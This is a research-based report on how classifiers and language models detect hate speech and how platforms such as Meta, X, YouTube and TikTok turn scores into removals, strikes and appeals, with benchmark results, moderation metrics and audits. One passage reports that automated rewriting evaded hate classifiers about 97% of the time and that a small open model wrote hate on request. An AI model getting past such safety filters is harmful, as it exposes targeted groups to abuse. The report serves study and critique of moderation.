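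With the swear words hidden, the models recognised harmless sentences much more accurately, and some got almost all of them right. Adding a swear word to harmless sentences made the models much less accurate, especially the larger ones. Asking the models to reason first reduced this effect in larger models but often increased it in smaller ones. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, was the least affected, so suitable training seems to help more than size.

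Hiding profanity also made the systems, particularly Perspective, miss more hate. This result is harder to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the swear word can be part of the attack, and the sentence may no longer be clearly hateful without it. The drop for harmless sentences is stronger evidence, although a swear word after a harmless sentence about a minority can also sound hostile.

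Posts that quote or condemn hate contain the same words as posts that express it. In Dragomir's test, Llama 3 wrongly flagged nearly all the quoted examples under a basic definition of hate speech, and 84% of them under a definition modelled on Meta's rule, which makes an exception for condemning and reporting hate. Qwen did best with a restrictive definition that excludes references to hate speech, but it still got more than half the quoted examples wrong. It also missed more hate under that definition than under most of the others. On a platform, such errors would affect people who post about abuse they have received and people who argue with their abusers.

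Reclaimed slurs are hard to classify because the text often does not show whether the author belongs to the group. The author's profile or earlier conversation might show this, but a classifier that sees one post has neither. *Qualitative analysis* gives the example of a post about taking out a braided hairstyle. Both student annotators inferred that the author was Black and joking about themselves, and labelled the post normal, while two language models labelled it offensive. The students were guessing the author's identity, as a human moderator would often have to.

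### What newer models do better

Four language models tested in September 2026 made far fewer of these mistakes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all from Chinese companies. Each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of non-hateful sentences it gets right, was between 0.95 and 0.97. Llama 3's balanced accuracy, calculated from Dragomir's error counts, was between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on the definition.

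Most of that improvement must have come from fewer false alarms, since Llama 3 already caught at least 93% of the hate. Quoted hate is the clearest example. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama 3 misclassified 94% of HateCheck's quoted examples, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. MiniMax, which Wang and Song single out for this weakness, misclassified 16%. The studies used different prompts, but the gap is probably too large for that alone to explain. Newer models may also have seen HateCheck in their training data, since it has been public since 2021.

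The newer models still flag general abuse as hate. All four misclassified the same 26 sentences, roughly ten times as many as Wang and Song would expect if the models made their mistakes independently. Of these sentences, 24 insulted an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." A researcher counting hate speech would treat that post as a false positive, though a platform that bans harassment might want to remove it anyway.

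A balanced accuracy of 0.96 would also be too low for automatic removal if it carried over to a real feed. With 96% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, under 7% of flagged posts would be hateful, given how rare hate speech is on Twitter. The false-positive rate on a real feed should be lower, because HateCheck's non-hateful sentences are meant to be difficult to classify and most real posts are easier. Measuring how much lower would require a test on ordinary posts.

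### Scores on a representative day of tweets

*HATEDAY* provides such a test. Tonneau and colleagues sampled tweets posted on 21 September 2022, excluding retweets. They drew 20,000 at random in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people tweet mainly in English. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. That average is higher than the 0.29% in the later audit of the same day, probably in large part because *HATEDAY* counts attacks on political groups as hate speech.

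The researchers compared classifiers by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above others. They sorted all posts from highest to lowest score, measured precision at each hateful post, and averaged the results. A perfect ranking scores 100%. Across models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the representative tweets. For Perspective, usually the best system, the size of this gap varied between languages.

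| Language | HateCheck | Research datasets | *HATEDAY* tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | Not tested | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | Not tested | 31.4% | 6.5% |

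Part of the gap between 87.2% on the English HateCheck and 9.4% on *HATEDAY*'s tweets comes from the measure, average precision. Ranking posts at random gives an average precision about equal to the share that are hateful, which is 69% for HateCheck and under 1% for *HATEDAY*. The *HATEDAY* score is therefore many times better than chance, while the HateCheck score is only moderately better. The lower score is still the relevant one for a platform, because its moderators work with the real share of hate. Even the best classifier could not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold for any language or country.

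Many of the classifiers' errors involved tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and on average made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hate speech. One asked which political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Classifiers were also more likely to miss hateful tweets when annotators had disagreed about them.

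The classifiers are still useful despite their low scores. The later audit found that models rank hate well even though they classify it badly, and that GPT-5.1 also classified it badly. In *HATEDAY*, people who reviewed only the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would find between 20% and 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million English tweets a day.

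These results cover public models, most of them available in August 2024, and a single day on one platform. Companies also have private models and can use an author's history, the surrounding conversation and user reports, all of which could improve detection. The samples contain few hateful tweets, only 31 in the Kenyan one, so the scores for individual countries are uncertain.

### Uneven errors across languages, dialects and groups

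The best classifiers in *HATEDAY* had an average precision of 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Across the twelve samples, classifiers did better where the groups covered by research datasets matched the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76). Performance had no clear relationship with the amount of labelled data, and English, which has the most data, had one of the lowest scores. Political hate was common in English-language and American tweets but rare in the research datasets. The match was closer in India, where average precision reached 42.9%, although the higher share of hate there also raises the score.

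Newer models also perform unevenly in languages with less training data. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies HateCheck's method to Southeast Asian languages. Accuracy on its Tamil sentences with implied hate ranged from 29% for a DeepSeek model to 94% for SeaLLM, a model built for the region. Accuracy on slurs ranged from 0% to 100%, but the scores are all multiples of one eighth, so that test probably contained eight sentences. High accuracy on hateful sentences alone is also hard to interpret, because a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

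Classifiers' results can also vary by dialect. In 2019, Thomas Davidson and colleagues reported racial bias in the datasets used to train classifiers. Work by Maarten Sap and colleagues that year indicated that classifiers may disproportionately penalise African American English, according to Fasching and Lelkes's review of earlier research. One likely cause is that annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mark friendly or neutral expressions as offensive. A model trained on those labels would learn to do the same, and adding more labels of the same kind would not fix the problem.

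Newer evidence suggests that slurs account for much of the remaining difference. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's non-hateful sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences about Black people contained one. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that exist for all seven groups, GLM's false-positive rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people, and the low end of the margin of error was close to zero. GLM was mostly reacting to the slurs, but in practice people who use them in a friendly way would still have their posts wrongly flagged. Most of HateCheck's sentences use standard English, so this was not a direct test of African American English.

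The same comparison showed a gap that wording cannot explain. Wang and Song took 325 hateful templates and changed only the target. For each group they calculated

excess miss rate = miss rate for the group − average miss rate for the other six groups

Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful sentences about women and around 1% of those about other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. For example, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hateful, but not the same sentence about women. In 2021, researchers found that trained classifiers missed abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups.

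The models' explanations suggest a reason. In 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song examined for Hy4, the model described the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but mentioned protected status when the target was another group. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this is weaker evidence than the miss rates. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly reduce the gap, and it unintentionally raised Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition does not mention immigration status.

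*HATEDAY* offers some support from real tweets. Among the missed tweets, gender-based hate was over-represented in 7 of the 12 samples and political hate in 10, while religious and racial hate were under-represented in most samples. However, the gender finding holds in only just over half the samples, and the samples do not hold wording constant as HateCheck does.

### Different systems, different answers

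Whether a post is flagged can also depend on which system the platform uses. In the comparison described earlier, Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on over 1.3 million sentences, including positive and neutral ones: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. For 98 of the 125 target groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

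The models agreed most about attacks involving sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about those involving education, social class or special interests. Hateful sentences about "woke people" received an average score of 0.94 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 from OpenAI's. Average scores for hateful sentences about Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because many hate speech rules do not protect political opinions or hobbies and the researchers did not give the models a definition. The disagreement about Christians is harder to justify, since religion is a standard protected characteristic.

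Two moderation systems can give a sentence the same score but disagree on whether to flag it, because their thresholds differ. OpenAI's moderation service appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that both scored at 0.5. The general language models had no fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing certain slurs, whatever score they gave it, but flagged sentences about other groups only at higher scores.

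The systems scored positive sentences differently. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. When a sentence called a group "great people" but referred to it with a racial slur for Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Neither result is simply wrong. A platform may want to remove praise for the Klan, and may or may not want to remove every use of a slur, but it has to check how its chosen system treats each.

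Telling a model to adopt a political view can further change what it flags. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were more likely to detect hate against the left when told to answer as left-wing people, and more likely to detect hate against the right when told to answer as right-wing people. The experiment shows that a prompt can introduce political bias, but not which way, if any, the models lean without such instructions.

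Safety training may make models more resistant to political personas. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) gave such personas to both ordinary models and "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training. The personas influenced the ordinary models less, and the ordinary models classified 69.0% of posts correctly, against 64.1% for the uncensored ones. Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution that they compared models as people deploy them and did not isolate the effect of safety training.

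All four models in Wang and Song's test had trouble with irony, treated target groups unevenly and were overconfident. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes, so a platform that sent only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss most of them. GLM and DeepSeek's confidence scores were better at indicating uncertainty. The four models had nearly the same accuracy, so a platform couldn't use accuracy to judge this and would need to check each model's confidence scores separately.

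### Hate written by machines

Most classifiers were trained on posts written by people, so they might miss hate speech written by a language model. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers on 7,838 hand-labelled texts about 34 groups, generated by six language models. The classifiers did reasonably well overall, with F1 scores of 0.86 for the best and 0.82 for Perspective.

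The classifiers did worse on text from newer models. Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.62 on text from GPT-4. The decline reflected the familiar problem of false alarms about profanity, as well as a failure to recognise more sophisticated hate. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective judged only 46% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts correctly, compared with 82% of GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues also found that software could automatically alter hateful texts to escape detection, and the most effective approach succeeded about 97% of the time.

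Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and broadly confirmed its findings, though they think the original slightly overstated them. OpenAI's newer moderation model was slightly harder to evade than its predecessor, but the amount of hate that language models produced had changed more. GPT-4 produced 312 to 321 hateful texts in the original study but none this time, in response to the same kinds of prompts. GPT-5-nano and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS also produced none. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, produced hate in 68% of its responses, so detection is still needed even when the large companies' models refuse to write hate.

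The replication used GPT-5-mini, a more recent model, to label most of its texts. On the original texts, the model matched the human labels 86% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.87, about the same as the best older classifier. It caught more hate than that classifier but raised more false alarms. Its F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.76 for texts about Black people. Unlike HateCheck's templates, these texts differed from group to group, so some groups may simply have had harder examples.

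## How a score becomes a removal or a suspension

A classifier's score has no effect until the platform attaches an action to it. Large platforms usually set different thresholds for different actions, because wrongly deleting a post does more damage than wrongly hiding it. For example, a platform might delete posts that score 0.95 or higher, hide those between 0.70 and 0.95 and queue them for human review, and leave lower-scoring posts alone unless a user reports them.

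The same post, under the same rule, can stay up, be hidden or be deleted depending on its score. "Norwegians should keep out of our town" scored 0.69 in the earlier example, so it would stay up and keep its full reach. After one training step it scored 0.73, so the platform would hide it and send it to a reviewer. Another company's classifier might give it 0.97, and the platform would then delete it before any employee saw it.

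The table shows what happens to 100,000 posts if the platform moves its deletion threshold. The figures are invented, but they assume that 290 of the posts are hateful, the same rate as on Twitter.

| Deletion threshold | Scores at which the post about Norwegians goes | Hateful posts deleted | Other posts deleted | Hateful posts left up | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 60 | 15 | 230 | 80% |
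| 0.70 | 0.97 and 0.73 | 150 | 350 | 140 | 30% |
| 0.60 | All three | 200 | 1,800 | 90 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.70 removes 90 more hateful posts and 335 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.60 removes another 50 hateful posts and 1,450 harmless ones, or 29 harmless posts for each hateful one. Facebook faced this trade-off in 2025, when changes meant to reduce mistakes also made violent and graphic content more common, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

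Where the threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a post has probability p of being hateful, leaving it up has an expected cost of p × m, where m is the harm of a missed hateful post. Deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w, where w is the harm of a wrongful deletion. Deletion is the better choice when

p > w / (w + m)

A platform that considers a wrongful deletion four times as bad as a miss should therefore delete only posts that are at least 80% likely to be hateful. As with Perspective's scores, the score cannot be used as this probability, p. In the table, only 90 of the 425 posts that score between 0.70 and 0.95 (21%) are hateful.

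### The queue and the report button

A platform could avoid deleting the 335 harmless posts by having people review all 425 first. At 30 seconds per post, this would take about three and a half hours. Reviewing the same share of the roughly 375 million tweets posted on the day that *HATEDAY* covers would fill about 1,700 eight-hour shifts. Lowering the review threshold to 0.60 would add nearly 5,900 shifts, with most of that time spent on harmless posts.

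Because reviewers can't keep up, platforms prioritize which posts they review first. Meta says it orders its queue by how severe the violation would be, how likely it is, and how fast the post is spreading. The order affects how far hateful posts spread. Sorting by score alone would put a post with a 90% chance of being hateful and 20 views still to come ahead of one with a 50% chance and 2,000 views to come, even though the first accounts for 18 expected hateful views and the second for 1,000.

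User reports are the other way into the queue, and can catch posts that the classifier scored too low. But somebody has to see a post before reporting it, and reports depend on who is in the audience. Members of a group who share a prejudice have little reason to report each other, and an author's opponents can report harmless posts in large numbers.

### Strikes, suspension and appeal

After a removal, the platform normally tells the user which rule the post broke and may record a strike against the account. Under the scale Meta introduced in 2023, the first strike brings a warning, and the next five can restrict particular features. The seventh stops the user from posting for a day, and the block lasts 30 days from the tenth strike onward. Meta's strikes expire after a year. YouTube gives a warning first, then terminates a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days. TikTok's strikes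 expire after 90 days, and it bans accounts that collect too many. All three companies can ban an account immediately if a violation is severe enough.

Because strikes accumulate, a classifier's mistakes can lead to a suspension. If the software wrongly deletes 1% of the 700 posts someone writes in a year, that person would collect seven strikes and a one-day block on Meta's scale without posting any hate. This is most likely to happen to people who often quote abuse or use reclaimed slurs, since classifiers make many of their mistakes on such posts.

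A successful appeal restores the post and should also undo the strike, though by then the post's usual audience may have moved on. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads who lose an appeal can ask the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds but does not control, to take their case. The Board picks only a few. Until recently it could rule on posts but not on penalties against accounts, which it planned to start reviewing in a 2026 pilot, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*.

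### What Meta changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rule, renamed it "hateful conduct", and announced that it would use automated enforcement less. The table compares the rule's old and current wording, both of which Meta publishes.

| Statement | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Women are household objects; a transgender person is "it" | Banned | Ban deleted |
| A group is like faeces or a disease | Banned | Ban deleted |
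| A group does not exist or should not exist | Banned | Ban deleted |
| "I hate" or "I can't stand" a group | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Banned | Explicitly allowed |
| Women should not serve in the military, police or teaching | Banned as economic exclusion | Explicitly allowed |
| Gay people should not hold those jobs | Banned as economic exclusion | Allowed if based on religious beliefs |
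| Black people are like farm equipment | Banned | Still banned |
| "No [group] allowed!" | Banned | Still banned |

The rewrite made substantial deletions, but some accounts overstate them. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists the comparison with farm equipment as newly permitted, but Meta moved that ban to its list of harmful stereotypes. The paper also lists filth and criminality, but the rule still bans insults about "dirtiness" and "basic criminality". Meta did delete the banned wording that matches "I really can't stand trans people like you", a HateCheck sentence from the previous section. The rule's introduction still says that Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the only kind it now spells out is saying that a group makes people sick.

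The change in enforcement was at least as important for automated removal. Meta's filters used to look for any violation. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said that they would now concentrate on illegal and "high-severity" violations, and that Meta would wait for a report before acting on less serious ones. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes him as saying that the filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. In the first table, Meta moved up a row and narrowed the range of posts the table applies to. Meta also said in its written announcement that it was ending most demotions of posts that its software only suspected of breaking the rules.

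Meta's examples of high-severity content are terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Hate speech is not among them, so Meta probably now acts on much of it only after someone reports it. However, the list of examples is not complete, and Meta divides hate speech into two tiers of severity. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful items, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The new rule and the new thresholds took effect together, so it is unclear from this figure which mattered more.

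### X, YouTube and TikTok

X relies more openly on hiding posts. In April 2023, Twitter announced in *Freedom of speech not reach* that it would label some posts that potentially broke its hateful conduct rule, make them harder to find and keep advertisements away from them. The label shows both the author and readers which rule is involved. At first, authors could only send feedback, with no guarantee of a reply or of regaining their reach, but X now lets them appeal.

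The policy covered only hateful conduct until July 2023, when X extended it to abusive behaviour and violent speech (*Freedom of Speech Not Reach*, 2023). The company said it would still remove the most serious violations. X's *California Terms of Service Report*, a filing for the second half of 2024, sorts all content into material that X leaves up, restricts or removes. A hateful post can therefore break X's rules and stay online with a label. A count of removals makes X look more lenient than a platform that deletes the same post, even if the post reaches a similar audience on both.

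YouTube's rules call for removing hateful videos. For videos that come close to breaking the rule, YouTube may turn off comments, likes and recommendations. Its software can remove a video by itself when its confidence is high, but YouTube says the software mostly flags videos for a person to judge.

TikTok relies more on automation. Its software checks each video at upload and either removes a likely violation or sends it to a moderator. TikTok may check a video again if users report it or it becomes popular. It leaves some videos up but keeps them out of its "For You" feed, where most people find new videos, so their reach depends largely on followers and searches. In 2025 the company said automation identified and took down more than 85% of the content removed for breaking its rules. That figure covers every rule, including those on nudity and spam, which software can apply more easily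 than a hate speech rule.

### Language models in place of reviewers

Meta has long paid outside firms such as Accenture to review posts. By March 2026 it was testing tools built on large language models to do more of this work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside firms and introduce the new systems over several years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Employees would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

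The early results that Meta gave covered adult sexual solicitation, scams and impersonation, but not hate speech. One system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. The uneven results for Tamil in the previous section suggest that a system can cover a language and still be unreliable at detecting hate speech in it.

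The replacement then moved quickly. In June, the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Axios, reported that AI was already doing half of the company's content review by then. Its headline refers to staff, but the 90% figure was a share of the workload. The two can differ a lot if software takes the quick, repetitive decisions and people keep the slow ones. In November, Accenture was cutting 950 jobs in Lisbon that served Meta, according to *Accenture streicht 950 Stellen für Meta in Portugal* (Seyfferth, 2026), though some may not have been moderation jobs.

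Meta employees told the Guardian that month that the new systems often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports their complaint that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian as reporting that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

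Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The employees' accounts don't show how common the errors are, but Meta and the employees could both be right, because Meta's figures are averages across different kinds of content. If reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, 13% fewer would be 87. The software could reach that number by doing much better than reviewers on nudity and somewhat worse on hate speech in Arabic.

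The Oversight Board cautiously welcomed the plan. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, expected fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users if the systems worked as Meta hoped. They also warned about sarcasm, coded language, invented facts and fast-moving crises, and asked Meta to publish its test results.

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on the use of large language models in content moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks how these models compare with classifiers and human reviewers at scale, and which cases a system should pass to a person. It also asks about bias, languages with little training data, images and audio, appeals, and ways to audit the models. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's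 new system and intends its guidance for the whole industry.

CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, responded with an example of the content such a system would have to recognize. An AI-generated Instagram video showed Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz under the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, used because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also complained that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings, a problem that a better classifier would not fix by itself.

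### The case for automation and the case for accountability

The simplest argument for automation is volume. The queue in the earlier example would need 1,700 reviewers a day for one rule on one platform, and it would still leave out most of the posts. Software is also faster, because it can act before a post has gathered much of an audience, while a person gets to the post only when it reaches the front of the queue. The argument that critics of automation accept most readily is that it protects reviewers' health. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has opposed much automated moderation, counts sparing people from disturbing material among automation's main benefits, but adds that the people who label such material to train the models face similar harm.

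EFF objects that companies have made automation permanent without making it accountable. In 2020, when platforms sent reviewers home during the pandemic and relied on software instead, it warned that emergency measures tend to outlast the emergency. As evidence of the harm, EFF cites documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked from Meta. According to these, the company's software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, a precision of 23%, and not that Meta deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. Either way, the figure concerns terrorism rules and older software, so it is weak evidence of how today's models handle hate speech.

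EFF wants automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, for example by choosing what they review first. It asks companies to disclose when they use automation, to audit it for bias, particularly in conflict zones and languages with little training data, and to have people decide appeals promptly. It also asks lawmakers not to force platforms to automate, even indirectly. A law could do that by setting a deadline that no human team could meet.

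Meta's 2026 plan partly meets these demands. It keeps people in charge of appeals against disabled accounts, but it includes no such commitment for appeals against the removal of a single post. The practical difficulty with human review of appeals is cost, since a company that automates because it cannot afford to review every post will not want to pay people to review every complaint. But there are far fewer appeals than posts, and wrongly removed posts should be more common among them than in an ordinary review queue.

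### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes some of this accountability law. It regulates how platforms handle illegal posts, but national and other EU laws determine which posts are illegal. The Act does not order platforms to delete all hate speech. Platforms must let anyone report illegal content and must give priority to reports from officially approved organisations, known as trusted flaggers. They must also warn, and then suspend, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor everything users post, which is some protection against the forced automation that EFF fears.

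In the EU, a platform that removes or demotes a post must send its author the statement of reasons described earlier, which has to disclose any use of automation. The author then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can let a language model remove a post, but it cannot decide a complaint by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services spread illegal content and threaten free expression.

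Platforms, except those run by small firms, must also send each statement of reasons to a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. Each entry records the type of content, the ground for the decision, the action and its date. It also records whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or human.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million entries from the first months of data and found that software had both detected and decided most cases. X was the exception, reporting that it used no automation. That is hard to believe, since X's own transparency reports describe software that detects violations. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared 353 million entries from the first 100 days with the platforms' reports and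 found many inconsistencies, most of them at X.

These studies cover 2023, before Meta's changes and before language models took over much of the reviewing. The database's design also limits them. Platforms fill in the entries themselves, and an entry does not include the post, so outsiders can't check whether the decision was right. Hate speech falls within a wider category of illegal or harmful speech, and a platform can instead record a violation of its terms under a vaguer heading. The label "automated" covers both matching a picture to one that a person has already judged and a language model's classification of a new joke. The database also covers only posts that a platform acted on, so a company that ignores hate speech adds no entries. A rise in entries can reflect more hate, stricter rules or better software.

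### Proactive rate and prevalence

Companies' own reports rely on other figures, such as the proactive rate, which is the share of the content a company acted on that it found before any user reported it. According to EFF, Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content that Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% "before any human sees it". That figure excludes posts that Facebook missed, so it does not measure how much of all such content Facebook caught.

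The platform in the first table, with its threshold at 0.95, deletes 75 posts. If users had reported three of them first, the proactive rate would be 72 out of 75, or 96%. The platform would still have missed 230 of the 290 hateful posts, and 15 of its deletions would be mistakes. If users then reported 50 of the missed posts and the platform deleted those as well, the rate would drop to 58%, although moderation had improved. A high proactive rate also does not mean that few people saw the posts, because a post that a million people viewed still counts as proactive if the software finds it before anyone reports it.

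Counts of enforcement mistakes have a similar gap, because they leave out hateful posts that stay up. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States after January 2025, while violating content remained about as rare as before for most types of violation. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, replied that a company that looks for fewer violations will make fewer wrongful removals. The first table supports this point, since raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 cuts wrongful deletions by 96% with no improvement in the classifier, while 90 more hateful posts stay up.

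Prevalence avoids the main problem with the proactive rate because it includes posts that the company missed, provided that people label a random sample of views. But it counts only violations of the company's current rule. When Meta stopped banning certain statements in January 2025, views of them no longer counted toward its hate speech prevalence, even if people saw them as often as before. The figure could therefore have stayed steady while users saw more posts that the old rule banned as hate speech.

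The prevalence a company reports also depends on how it counts violations. In its July 2023 update, X said that more than 99.99% of post impressions came from "healthy" content, which would put all violations below 0.01% of impressions. Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech alone made up about 0.29% of tweets on the day they studied. X measured impressions rather than tweets, and hateful posts may draw few views. But we would also expect a gap if X counted every post it had not identified as a violation as healthy.

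Finally, prevalence is an average over all users, and some see more hate than others. Suppose 200 of every million views are of hateful posts, a prevalence of 0.02%, and half of those 200 views come from the 1% of users who spend their time in the most hostile groups. If these users each view as many posts as other users do, they account for 10,000 of the million views, and 1% of what they see is hateful, which is 50 times the published prevalence.

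## How much hateful content is removed

Meta publishes the prevalence of hateful conduct, the amount it acts on and how much of that it finds before users report it, but not the share of all hateful posts that it removes. To estimate that share, outsiders have to sample hateful posts without knowing what the platform will do with them, then check which ones are still up. Tonneau and colleagues did this for Twitter in the audit that also gave the 0.29% prevalence figure.

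### One day of tweets, five months later

The audit started from the 375 million public tweets and retweets posted on 21 September 2022. The researchers excluded retweets and drew 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, 540,000 in all. Two thirds of each sample was random. The other third favoured tweets with many early likes, replies, retweets and quotes, so that it would represent what people see rather than what they post. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's hateful conduct rule, and the lead author reviewed every tweet that any of them had labelled hateful. In February 2023 the team used Twitter's data service to check which tweets still existed.

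Scaling up the samples gives an estimate of about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages, 11,000 of them violent. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in the order they appeared would see a hateful one about every two days. Someone reading tweets in French would see more than one a day, and someone reading in Portuguese would see one every five days.

The random samples for the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets, of which 144 (20.4%) were no longer available five months later. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the 706. The other 11.8% had been deleted individually, and the data do not show whether Twitter or the user deleted them. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets, but even the lower figure includes tweets from accounts it suspended for other reasons.

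| Kind of tweet | Number in the random samples | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Violent hate | 60 | 20.0% |
| Other hate | 646 | 20.4% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% |
| Scams | 147 | 56.5% |

Harmless tweets also disappear, because users delete them and spammers lose their accounts. After adjusting for language and a few features of the tweet, such as whether it was a reply, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than other tweets (margin of error −0.4 to 5.6). When they also adjusted for the user's profile, scams and adult content, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. In the same calculation, the gap was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Most of the hateful tweets that disappeared would probably have done so even if they had not been hateful.

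Twitter did suspend some hateful users, but it acted far less against them than against spammers. Overall, it suspended 8.4% of the people who had posted the hateful tweets and 8.2% of everyone else. But those figures include Arabic and Turkish accounts, of which it suspended 27% and 10%, probably in large part over spam and adult content. In the other six languages combined, it suspended 9.0% of users who had posted hateful tweets and 4.9% of other users. Tonneau and colleagues also compared users while allowing for what else they had posted that day. Those with a hateful tweet had about 1.7 times the odds of suspension of those with a neutral one, while users who had posted scams or adult content had 4.6 times the odds.

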